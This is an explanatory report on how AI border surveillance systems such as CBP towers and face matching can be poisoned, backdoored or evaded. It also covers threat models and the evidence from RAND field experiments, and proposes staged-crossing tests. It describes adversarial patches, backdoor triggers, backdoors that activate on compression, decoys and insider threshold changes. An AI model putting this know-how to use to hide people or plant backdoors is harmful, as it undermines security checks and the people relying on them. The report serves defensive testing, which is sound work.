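# Data Poisoning and Adversarial Evasion of AI Border Surveillance

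## How AI border surveillance works and where it can be attacked

Border agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to detect people, vehicles and boats in camera and radar data, and to compare travellers' faces with stored photographs. These models learn from large numbers of labelled examples, such as thermal images of distant people, instead of following hand-written rules. This lets an adversary attack them in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model makes the errors the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes what a sensor receives so that the unaltered model gives a wrong answer.

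Much of the public record concerns the United States, where Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), watches the borders from towers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits such programmes for Congress, and its *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the number of fielded towers at 803. One passage in it gives 830, which Gullo (2026) repeats in *An Explosion of Surveillance Towers is Coming to U.S. Borders*. The lower figure fits the plan, since adding 1,497 new towers to 803 makes the 2,300 that CBP expects to have by March 2034. The new towers are long-range models for coasts and waters. CBP wants autonomous functions on all 2,300, but the existing 803 include older video towers still awaiting upgrades. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* puts the number of standard-range towers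 built around AI from the start at somewhat over 350.

### From the sensor to the patrol

In CBP's 2020 description, which appears in San Marcos Corridor News' *CBP's Autonomous Surveillance Towers Declared A Program Of Record*, a tower's radar detects movement, a camera turns to the spot, and algorithms search the image for people or vehicles. A ground sensor can also give the first cue. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) describes a slide from a CBP briefing for contractors in which an unattended ground sensor alerts a tower. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Markup that people had talked about this hand-over from ground sensor to camera for more than twenty years and that it "never seemed to work". If the first cue fails, the camera may never turn to the person, and then even an accurate image model has no picture of them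 to search.

The camera's video goes to an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds in a frame and gives the box a label, such as "person", and a confidence score. A tracker then links the boxes across frames into the path of one object. Trackers commonly wait for several detections before they open a track, and they bridge short gaps by predicting where the object should be next. One bad frame therefore seldom matters. An attacker has to spoil most of the frames, at changing distances and angles, so laboratory results on single photographs call for caution.

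Where the computing happens affects what people can check afterwards. Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* reports that GDIT, a contractor that supplied 200 of the existing towers in Texas, has unveiled one that recognises images on site. A satellite link is enough for this tower because it doesn't need to send full-quality video to the people monitoring it. However, those people may never see a target that the detector misses, and unless the tower keeps its own recording, there is nothing to audit later.

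Detections from many towers then have to appear on one screen. CBP planned a shared map for this, the Common Operating Picture, which would merge sensor feeds and classify detections as potential threats. The programme received no funding in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and CBP officials told GAO that it was effectively on pause. It has since become a project within the tower programme. In the meantime, some towers use Lattice, software from the manufacturer Anduril, to combine data from separate systems. Sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors into one judgement, can catch one sensor's mistake but can also spread it, because a false track on a shared map looks like a true one.

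In *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*, Hysen (2023) testified as DHS's chief information officer that the towers' vision models identify potential threats and present them to human agents, who decide what to do. CBP wants agents to do less of this. In planning documents that The Markup obtained, operators "would need only to periodically monitor the system for accountability and compliance". By The Markup's count, CBP wanted to automate nine of the twelve components in its border command system, only one of which ran autonomously in early 2024.

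Europe has comparable systems, but less is publicly known about them. In August 2025 Frontex, the EU's border agency, coordinated a 60-day pilot on Bulgaria's border with Turkey. Drones streamed live video to a command centre and flagged movements to operators, according to two officials who attended a closed meeting in Warsaw and are cited in Pulitzer Center's *American AI Arrives on Fortress Europe's Borders. At What Cost?* (2025). Frontex confirmed in writing that the "research and innovation pilot" took place, but the journalists' requests for precise details were refused, so it is not publicly known what software raised the alerts. The same investigation describes Anduril towers with Lattice on England's south-east coast. If these run the same detection models as the American towers, which is also not publicly known, a weakness in those models would affect both countries.

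Official crossing points have a shorter pipeline. A camera photographs the traveller, and CBP's Traveler Verification Service matches the face to photographs in DHS databases. GAO dates the service's deployment to 2021 for air travel and 2025 for cruise ships. The matcher again outputs a score, here for how similar two faces are. One attack specific to this setting is the face morph, a portrait blended from two people so that both may match it.

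### How a detector learns, and what its threshold does

An object detector is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, people first draw a box around each object in a large set of images and name the object's class. The training software runs an image through the formula, compares the predicted boxes with the human-drawn ones, and measures the difference as a single number, the loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this across the whole set of images, usually many times. In symbols, training searches for the parameters θ that minimize the average of L(f(x; θ), y), where x is an image, y the human labels, f the detector and L the loss.

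Training fits the model's parameters to whatever patterns separate people from background in the images supplied, without any definition of what a person is. If nearly all the footage came from dry summers, the model may do badly in snow even without an attack.

In use, the detector proposes many boxes per frame and gives each a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. The system discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. It can still miss a real target or raise a false alarm by reporting a target that isn't there. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

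As a hypothetical example, 20 people pass a tower in one night. With the threshold at 0.4, the system reports 19 of them but also raises 400 false alarms over cattle, bushes and shadows. At 0.7, it raises only 40 false alarms but reports only 15 of the people. Even then, 40 of the 55 alerts are false, because people are rare in the footage. The right threshold depends on how serious a missed person is compared with a wasted drive, and on how many alerts the staff can review.

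The threshold also determines how far an attacker must lower the score to avoid detection. If the threshold is 0.7, a person who scores 0.9 in plain view only has to bring the score down to 0.69 to be missed. An attacker can also cause so many false alarms that operators raise the threshold or stop paying attention, and the system then starts to miss people who did nothing to deceive it.

### From collected footage to the next update

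An attacker can interfere with a surveillance tower's AI model while it is being developed, long before anyone walks past the camera. Development starts with footage. Mike Wagner, a GDIT vice president, told Defense One, in an article that Washington Technology carried, that the models for the company's towers draw on what people have seen in border operations over the past 10 to 20 years. The labels he described are fairly specific: a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle, a person with a backpack. This is a vendor's account of its own product. GDIT had "found a provider" that trained the models, which matters for security because it means at least two companies stand between the footage and the agency that relies on the result.

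Next, people label the objects by hand or correct boxes that an older model has proposed. If they are in a hurry, they can miss the older model's errors, which then pass into the new labels. The developer then trains the new model, often by adapting someone else's general-purpose model with border footage. The finished parameters go to the tower as a file, sometimes compressed to suit a small computer.

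The software changes after it is deployed. GDIT's design allows remote updates, and Wagner cited as an advantage that the company can "quickly validate on our side" before sending new technology to the field. Anduril's long-range tower passed CBP's acceptance test in November 2024, and the company then enlarged the team of engineers refining its autonomous functions, according to a company statement carried by Unmanned Airspace. An acceptance test covers only the software version tested. An auditor two years later has to establish which version the tower is running, what data went into it and who changed either one. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and who changed it.

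Updating a model also gives attackers another chance to poison its training data. If new footage from the border goes into the next round of training, people who appear in that footage have some influence over the next model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a similar risk in industrial control. Operators there often retrain attack detectors on signals from the running plant to keep up with gradual drift, and an attacker can feed in false signals during that period so that a later attack passes as normal. No public evidence shows anyone doing this to a border network.

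### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which the attacker acts, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Evasion attacks happen at deployment, when the model's parameters θ are fixed. The attacker looks for an adversarial example, which is an input x + δ that makes the loss L(f(x + δ; θ), y) large while the change δ stays within some limit, often one so small that a person wouldn't notice the change.

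That definition suits digital files best. An attacker outside a border network cannot edit the file and has to change the scene itself, which NIST calls a physically realizable attack. NIST considers object detectors harder to deceive than models that give one label to a whole picture. The attack must succeed in many boxes of different sizes and survive changes in distance, angle, light and camera quality. Much of the research uses an adversarial patch, a visible pattern computed to make a model misread the scene containing it.

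In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, so minimizing the loss produces different parameters. Label flipping, the crudest form, attaches wrong labels to unaltered images. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies images but does not control their labels. This fits the border fairly well, since a stranger can step in front of a camera but cannot reach the people who annotate the footage.

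How easily a tester notices poisoning depends on the attacker's aim. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything, so routine accuracy tests usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen cases, so average accuracy barely changes. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind "notoriously challenging to defend against". They use a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks by someone who gains control of the model and its parameters, for instance as a supplier.

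A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a pattern or object chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, is present. In the classic form, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and gives them a false label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, but behaves normally until the trigger appears in front of a sensor. The trigger must be rare in ordinary scenes, or the fault would show up in everyday use. According to the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. At a border, the attacker would have to reach the supply chain first and then, perhaps years later, bring the trigger into the tower's view. However, someone who controls the training code can plant a backdoor without supplying any images. A test set that lacks the trigger will not expose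 either kind of backdoor.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, while a black-box attacker has no access to its internals. Gray-box attacks lie between, for instance when the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters. In some black-box methods, the attacker submits inputs to the target model and studies its outputs, and recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A tower does not normally return outputs to outsiders, so they are more likely to rely on transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works against a different one. White-box tests are still worth running because they measure the worst case and because a supplier's employee may have full knowledge of the model.

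A tester has to write such assumptions down in a threat model, which describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. Claims about defences also depend on the threat model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat, and a defence that has faced only older, generic attacks has not been seriously tested. A certified defence has a mathematical guarantee that holds only for a stated class of changes, such as alterations below a certain size.

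### Hacking, jamming and hiding behind terrain

Much of what can go wrong with a surveillance network does not involve deceiving a model. An intruder who logs into the map server can delete a track without knowing anything about machine learning, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI to conventional cybersecurity. Jamming can cover a receiver's signal with noise, and a ridge can hide a person from a camera. A better detector would not help in any of these cases, because the model either receives no usable signal or has its output deleted afterwards.

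When the system misses a target in camera footage, a rough test is whether a careful person could have found it in the same recording. If so, the fault lies after the sensor, in the detector, the threshold or the tracker. The miss may still be an ordinary error rather than an attack, since the two can look identical from outside. Jamming is often easier to spot because equipment checks pick up a sensor that suddenly returns noise, whereas every instrument reads normal after a successful evasion.

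The categories overlap. Someone who breaks into a training server and swaps labels is using hacking to poison data, so the defender needs both access controls and checks on the data. Evasion does not require computation, and the NIST taxonomy lists wigs and masks worn to fool face verification among its real-world cases.

The table lists the stages in order, from the model's first footage to a patrol's response. Its last column marks the stages where the attack is ordinary intrusion or deception of people, which conventional security has to handle.

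| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Likely result | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage collection | Scenes or files that later become training data | Errors on chosen cases, or a backdoor | Data poisoning |
| Labelling | Boxes and class names | Misses or false alarms for the affected class | Data poisoning |
| Training | Training code, or a general-purpose model from outside | A backdoor that routine accuracy tests do not reveal | Model poisoning or backdoor |
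| Delivery and updates | The parameter file or the threshold setting | A changed model on many towers at once | Model poisoning, usually by way of hacking |
| Radar or ground sensor | The signal that gives the first cue | The camera never turns, or turns to the wrong place | Evasion if a trained model reads the signal; otherwise jamming or spoofing (sending false signals) |
| Camera and object detector | The appearance of a person, vehicle or scene | A score below the threshold and so a miss, or a false alarm | Evasion, or use of a backdoor's trigger |
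| Tracker | The run of detections from frame to frame | A broken path, or two people merged into one | Evasion |
| Shared map | Tracks and positions in the database | Missing or invented targets for every user of the map | Hacking |
| Operator | The number of false alarms on the screen | Ignored alerts, or a higher threshold | Deception of people, often by way of evasion |
| Patrol | Reports that send agents to a place | Agents in the wrong area during a real crossing | Deception of people |

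## Deciding which attackers and methods to plan for

A border network has more points of attack than any team can test. A threat model narrows the work by describing each attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget and tolerance of being caught, in enough detail for a tester to choose a test. "Criminals may try to fool the cameras" is too vague. A more useful entry describes a smuggling group that wants to get one vehicle past one tower unreported, has never seen the detection software, and will abandon the route if agents discover the method. From this, the tester knows to count missed detections and use black-box attacks.

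A threat model should state what the attacker wants from the whole surveillance network. A smuggler wants no patrol to arrive, and doesn't care whether the detector misses the vehicle or the patrol is busy chasing a decoy. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) argues that threat models too often ignore the system around the machine-learning model.

They also want the budget to include people's time. Researchers usually measure the effort behind a black-box attack by counting queries to the target model. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. A smuggler in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's method. At a border, the budget should also cover field trials, the number of people who must keep the secret, and the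 value of a load that agents seize.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the American research organisation RAND, examines how practical such attacks are for military opponents. It suggests four questions for turning a threat model into a decision. Does the adversary want to interfere with this system? What could it plausibly do to the AI's output? What would that cost? What could the defender do about it, and at what cost?

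### What attackers have done to border sensors

The publicly reported cases of interference with border drones involve satellite positioning, which drones use to navigate and to put coordinates on what they film. For one early demonstration, according to AIN's *U.S. Investigating Spoofing* (2012), DHS invited a team from the University of Texas at Austin to bring its spoofing equipment and an unmanned helicopter of a type that police departments use to a test range in New Mexico in April 2012.

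The best-known claim of a real attack dates from December 2015. Defense One's *DHS: Drug Traffickers Are Spoofing Border Drones* (2015) reported remarks by Timothy Bennett, a science and technology manager at DHS. He said that traffickers were spending money on spoofing and jamming GPS, and that agents mapping drug routes could not get good coordinates "because we're getting spoofed". DHS could not tell the outlet how often this happened. A month later, DHS said that the statement was an error and that nobody had spoofed the drones, according to RNT Foundation's *U.S. Official Says Cartels Jamming GPS on Southern Border* (2025). The foundation had no obvious motive to play the threat down, since it campaigns for more resilient navigation. Although its account of the retraction is second-hand, the 2015 story is too weak to count as a confirmed incident.

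In 2016, few people were in a position to know how often attackers spoofed satellite navigation signals. At a meeting of the US government's advisory board on satellite navigation that May, vice-chair Bradford Parkinson said that spoofing was poorly monitored and that academics had staged most of the known cases. Another member pointed out that spoofers are built to escape detection.

The evidence for jamming is better. In September 2025 Christopher Erickson, a US Air Force official responsible for positioning and spectrum, told a conference that GPS jamming was increasing along the Mexican border. He called it purposeful and linked it to cartels "moving things across the border", according to Location Business News. Dana Goward, president of the RNT Foundation, told the outlet that the cartels jam partly to distract and delay Border Patrol drones. The article doesn't give the number of incidents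 or identify any affected drones.

A defender's own side can also disable a sensor. In February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone that it had mistaken for a threat (Fortune, 2026). Defenders who record lost sensors as attacks without checking for such errors will overestimate the adversary.

None of these border cases involved an attack on an AI model. A drone given a false position can recognise a person correctly and still report them in the wrong place. A closer case comes from China, where two people defeated a facial recognition check in 2018 to defraud the tax system. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists it as a camera hijack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on evasion, counts it as a real evasion attack, though "more of a brute-force attack" than the kind researchers study. The case matters more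 for face matching at official crossings than for surveillance towers.

Public records of AI security incidents of any kind are sparse. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse and colleagues gathered only 32 incidents and found that published reports usually omit the details about the company and its system that would explain an attacker's motives. Many of the incidents resulted from neglecting ordinary security practices. A successful evasion of a surveillance tower might never reach such a database, because it sets off no alert.

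### RAND's case that hiding from AI is difficult

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. In their scenario, one side uses cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic to search for a valuable vehicle that the other side is trying to hide.

Their first experiment measured how much it helps an attacker to know the target model. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 small images in ten equally common classes, and it labelled 73% of clean test images correctly. They then altered the images using the gradient, ∇ₓL(f(x; θ), y), which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. An attacker who has the model can calculate this directly. Anyone else has to train a substitute model, calculate the gradient on that, and rely on the altered images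 also fooling the target, which is called transfer.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the model's design | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data and the design | 10% |
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. An attacker who knew nothing about the model therefore destroyed most of its useful accuracy, and keeping the model completely secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. When the team blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an attacker with a different camera, accuracy recovered only to 20%. Zhang and colleagues also tested keeping spare models in case someone steals the first. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10% to 12% under a black-box attack, worse than a single model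 trained on all of it.

The attack behind these numbers altered every pixel of a digital file rather than a physical scene, and the classifier was deliberately simple, so the numbers are less alarming than they look. RAND recommends that the military repeat the test on the models it actually uses.

For the second experiment, the team printed adversarial patches and filmed a Jeep with a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the three object detectors. When they inserted the patches digitally into images, detection fell almost to zero. In the field, the printed patches still disrupted detection at low altitude, but the effect disappeared above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. RAND estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against aircraft many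 miles away. It also calculated that even a patch effective in 99% of frames would leave a moving vehicle detectable every 3.3 seconds on average.

The 100-foot figure makes the field trial sound more precise than it was. Two of the detectors were trained on satellite images of towns and suburbs, and one of them often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. The study shows example frames but doesn't report a success rate for each height.

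The third experiment tested a detector for synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from echoes collected as the sensor moves. The team trained the detector to find and name military vehicles in these pictures, then added simulated reflections to the vehicles. The detector's score, which combines finding each vehicle with naming it correctly on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32. It rose to 56 after the team retrained the detector on pictures containing the reflections. This shows that defenders who have examples of a trick can often train a detector to resist it. The team ran the experiment entirely in software and did not test reflections strong enough to cover a vehicle completely.

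Retraining also has to wait until someone notices the attack. RAND compares the problem to the radar contest of the Second World War, in which the side that recognised a defeated device sooner and replaced it faster had the advantage. It expects a countermeasure to take days or weeks to develop and a software update to take hours to distribute. It doesn't estimate how long noticing the attack would take, because that "depends on luck and spot check frequency" or on statistical alerts. A border agency can at least control the spot checks, so a tester should plant a missed detection and measure how long it goes unnoticed.

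In RAND's last comparison, crude methods worked better than a sophisticated one. A computed attack lowered a speaker-recognition model's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while two simple ways of degrading the recording lowered it to 56% and 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the computed attack, because its inventors designed it to defeat speech-to-text models rather than speaker-recognition models.

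### Transfer, distance and decoys

The opposing view starts from the attacker's motivation. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions*, Alhajjar (2022), a mathematician at the US Military Academy, warns that military opponents have "the time, energy, and ability" to construct these attacks. Alhajjar adds that an attacker without access to a model can use transfer to approximate a white-box attack, and RAND's own first experiment supports this point about transfer. However, the essay gives no costs or field results, and its examples come mainly from laboratories, the kind of evidence RAND questions.

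RAND's 100-foot limit may not hold for border cameras, because it comes from tests with one camera, one lens and patches of a particular size. A pattern stops working when it covers too few pixels, and a tower's zoom lens may capture a distant person in as many pixels as RAND's drone captured a nearby Jeep. A camera beside a vehicle lane is only a few yards from its subject. Cameras near the ground also capture the sides of people and vehicles, which have more room for a pattern than the surfaces visible from above. Later camera experiments have also produced stronger physical attacks than RAND's patches. The 100-foot result therefore supports giving low priority to patches meant to fool cameras on high-flying aircraft, but a tester can't apply it to a tower without measuring how large targets appear in that tower's footage.

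RAND also left out decoys because of limited time and its sponsor's preference, though it acknowledges that false alarms could overwhelm the defender's staff. This omission matters a great deal at a border because a smuggler who wants to hide has to defeat the detector in most frames along a route, while a decoy only has to fool it long enough to raise an alert, and the smuggler can send out several. However, RAND notes that each decoy gives the defender an example to train on.

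Finally, RAND excluded attacks in which an intruder alters sensor data inside the network, reasoning that someone with such access could do more destructive things. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, agree that an intruder will often find ordinary hacking more practical than a computed attack. But they expect such intruders to start targeting the AI's output, for instance by slowing the system down, flooding it with false positives or quietly reducing its accuracy. A border agency should take that possibility seriously, since an intruder who wants to keep using a blind spot has good reason not to break anything.

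### Do real attackers compute gradients?

To learn what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and abuses, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages resembled nothing in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that attackers have known for decades.

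This evidence favours planning for crude methods first, but the researchers examined only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A well-computed attack would ideally make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and the researchers would never have examined such a page. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

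Later papers often repeat the conclusion without adding evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients against such software. Smith and Ingram cite Apruzzese and colleagues as well as RAND. An auditor who finds the claim in all these sources still has only three pieces of evidence for it: one phishing study, one database search and one set of military experiments.

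An attacker may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an adversary could try random changes and keep whichever works best. This requires feedback, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* finds that attackers in known cases first found a way to query the model without limit. Towers give outsiders very little feedback. A smuggler can see whether a patrol arrives, but this test is slow, uses resources each time, and may have nothing to do with the detector, since the nearest agents could have been busy elsewhere. An automated face check gives a result within seconds. Limits on repeated attempts are therefore more useful at a crossing point than at a tower, where the comparable precaution is to keep patrol responses and alert records together and look for people who seem to be probing.

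### Whether AI lowers the skill required

Capable AI systems could weaken the argument that these attacks demand too much expertise. Emily Jia of the security company ReliaQuest reports that attackers mostly use AI within their existing methods, to save time and make the results more convincing. ReliaQuest sells protection against such attacks, but its finding that the methods are familiar is modest.

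In a case from July 2026, researchers at the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails that hid harmless text to get past filters, including AI-based ones. The attackers used language models to scale up the campaign. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) describes the case in an AI-generated summary. The trick is crude, so AI seems to have added more volume than sophistication.

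The direct consequence for a border network is easier phishing, which gives outsiders a better chance of obtaining an employee's password and, with it, an insider's access. Programming has also become easier, and training a substitute model requires a good deal of it, so a tester should no longer assume that a smuggling group lacks the software skills for a computed attack. The field work is harder to hand over to an AI system, because somebody still has to try the method outdoors, in changing light, against a tower whose detections the attacker can't see.

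### Four attackers worked through

The entries in the table are working assumptions for a fictional network, which an agency would replace with its own intelligence.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge and access | Budget | Tolerance of being caught | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling group | One load passes without meeting a patrol | Watches towers and patrols from outside; no access to software | Money for equipment, little time for research | Fairly high, if the load gets through | Ordinary concealment, decoys, loss of position signals |
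| Hostile state | A lasting blind spot, or overload during a crisis | May steal the model or build a close substitute | Large, with specialist staff | Low in peacetime, higher in a crisis | White-box evasion, intrusion, jamming at scale |
| Dishonest supplier | Pass acceptance tests while hiding a defect or a backdoor | Training data, code, parameters and updates | Small, because the access comes with the contract | Very low | Provenance, hidden behaviour, differences between versions |
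| Insider | Let particular crossings through, for money or under threat | A valid account and knowledge of routines | Very small | Low | Permissions, threshold changes, deleted tracks |

The smuggling group most resembles the documented cases. It has no reason to fool an AI model if jamming a drone or hiding behind a ridge works just as well. It is also highly tolerant of being caught, so it could plausibly use conspicuous methods. A bright pattern that would make any operator suspicious can still succeed if no operator looks at the video until morning.

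A hostile state can afford research that a smuggler can't, and it may accept widespread interference. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) cites a report by six European countries in which radio interference affected almost 123,000 flights, with much of it attributed to Russian sources. This too was jamming and spoofing, so it is little evidence of whether any state has prepared attacks on surveillance models. If a state found a reliable weakness in a detector, it would probably save it, because RAND expects such an attack to work only once if the defender discovers it. Years without an incident would therefore be weak evidence of safety from hostile states.

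An honest supplier can pass on a model that somebody else has corrupted, so the division between honest and dishonest suppliers is less clear than the table suggests. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. These exploited a file format that can run an attacker's code when a developer opens the file, and similar ones were still turning up a year later. Smith and Ingram also describe research on backdoors that stay inactive until the model is compressed to run on a cheaper computer. An agency that tests the supplier's original and then installs a compressed copy on its towers could miss such a backdoor, so the acceptance test has to use the file that will run in the field.

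The insider needs the least skill of the four. Someone with the right permissions can raise a confidence threshold for an hour. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP Has Not Ensured Safeguards for Data Collected Using Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) found that CBP's drone surveillance systems were at increased risk from "trusted insiders and external sources". The audit is old and describes a risk rather than an attack, but it covers CBP's own systems, which few studies of adversarial AI do.

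With a limited budget, a sensible first round of tests covers the smuggler's simple methods and the insider's permissions, because these tests cost little and don't assume rare expertise. The supplier comes next, since one bad update can reach hundreds of towers. Computed patches warrant a smaller white-box trial, starting with the cameras that see people and vehicles at close range. If the patches cause no misses even when the testers have full knowledge of the model, the agency has reason to spend less on weaker versions of the same attack.

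Planners should revise the order when the facts change. RAND advises defenders to prioritize protecting model parameters and training data. If either leaks, the smuggling group's "knowledge" entry may immediately be wrong, because whoever took the files can sell them to the group.

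## Measuring detection before any attack

The effect of an attack is the difference between two miss rates, so a tester has to start by measuring the baseline, which is the miss rate for people who are not trying to deceive the system. Suppose a tower fails to report 60 of 100 crossings by volunteers carrying an adversarial patch. If the same tower misses 5 of 100 people who carry nothing unusual, the patch is a serious problem. If it misses 55, the patch may have had no effect, because a gap of five crossings in samples of this size could easily be chance. A smuggler would also have little need for a patch against a tower that already misses more than half of the people crossing.

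The main public assessments of CBP's towers don't give a detection rate. GAO lists detection, availability and data transmission as the tower programme's three key performance parameters, and reports that the older towers met all three. It doesn't give the detection rate that CBP required or the rate that the towers achieved, and CBP had not begun testing for future deployments. According to FedScoop, CBP says that four vendors have passed its "autonomy test", which involves outside validators and agents. A pass is hard to interpret without knowing the number of crossings and the test conditions.

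Arrest figures are a poor measure of how well surveillance detects people. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Government Accountability Office complained in 2017 that bad data made it hard for Border Patrol to determine what its surveillance technology achieved. Stations in the Rio Grande Valley of Texas had credited one type of fixed tower with helping in 500 cases in six months, although every tower of that type was in Arizona. Even accurate arrest counts would mislead, because they omit people whom nobody detected. EFF also cites a RAND study that found strong evidence that these fixed towers reduced apprehensions. One official attributed this to migrants who had begun to "walk around the viewshed", the area visible from a tower. Fewer arrests near a tower may therefore mean that it detects people poorly, or that it detects them well and they avoid it.

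### Deaths within range of the towers

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an investigation that MIT Technology Review published with Times of San Diego in September 2026. It begins with José Morales Bernal, who walked into southern New Mexico on April 8, 2024, within range of three surveillance towers. Landfill workers noticed him before Border Patrol did. He died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower, according to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026).

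The reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. A companion summary, *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), describes the method. Two volunteer groups, Humane Borders and No More Deaths, supplied most of the records for Arizona, California and New Mexico. Texas has no statewide collection, so the reporters asked sheriffs in 17 counties for records and got usable ones from 14. They took the tower positions from EFF's map and checked old satellite images to see whether each tower was standing when the person died. A medical examiner helped them estimate times of death from descriptions of the bodies, and they used terrain data to estimate whether a hill blocked the tower's view.

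They counted more than 1,050 people who died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026. More than 110 of them died in range of the autonomous towers that Anduril has built since 2021. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death in range, though one death can count for several towers where ranges overlap, as they did around Morales. The true total is probably higher, because EFF's map lacks about 200 of the towers in service and No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Database* cannot include people whose bodies nobody has found.

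Advertised range, however, is a generous test of what a tower should have seen. EFF gives a reported maximum of 7.5 miles for detecting a person with one General Dynamics model, and adds that the range varies with regional requirements. A circle with that radius covers about 177 square miles, half of which lies more than 5.3 miles from the tower. Hills further reduce the visible area. Around Otay Mountain, near San Diego, at least 138 of the deaths in the past four years fell within range. Terrain analysis found a clear line of sight to more than half of these places, according to *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). The camera may have had no view of the others, which are a large minority.

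Current and former agents, explaining the failures, told the reporters that algorithms had classed groups of people as cattle, some towers had missed crossings entirely, and agents were sometimes spread too thin to answer an alert. Broken towers may also have contributed, since 30% of the older camera towers were out of order according to a Border Patrol memo that NBC News obtained in October 2024. The cattle accounts matter most for a tester because they describe an ordinary classification error with the same result as a successful evasion attack. The published summaries give no figure for how often this error happened.

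Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers once they are delivered, and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection. Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, said the towers use AI to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. Beckham said CBP evaluates the towers on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. Neither reply included a detection rate, and MIT Technology Review said neither addressed the substance of its questions.

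Anduril's second point is logically correct, since a tower may have detected someone whom no agent then went to help. The deaths also cannot be used to calculate a miss rate, however many more of them reporters find, because they leave out everyone whom a tower detected and a patrol picked up alive. But each death is a reason to check the tower's records for that day. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that Border Patrol does not disclose which alerts came in around a death, and that it typically deletes footage after 30 days unless it opens an internal review. Some bodies lay unnoticed for months, so the relevant footage had probably been deleted by the time they were found. Sources told the reporters that CBP has never audited deaths near its towers.

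### A test with known crossings

An agency can measure how often its towers detect people by staging crossings. Volunteers walk planned routes at planned times while the towers run as usual, with the software version and confidence threshold that agents rely on. The operators shouldn't know the schedule, or they will watch the screens more closely than on a normal night. One supervisor knows the schedule and can stop a patrol from setting out after a volunteer.

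The tester also needs ground truth, a record of where each walker was that doesn't depend on the system under test. The walkers can carry position loggers to provide it, with a separate camera at the start and end of the route as a check. The loggers and the tower must be synchronized to an accurate clock. If the tower's clock is two minutes off, the tester may match an alarm to the wrong crossing, or count an alarm triggered by a cow as the detection of a walker.

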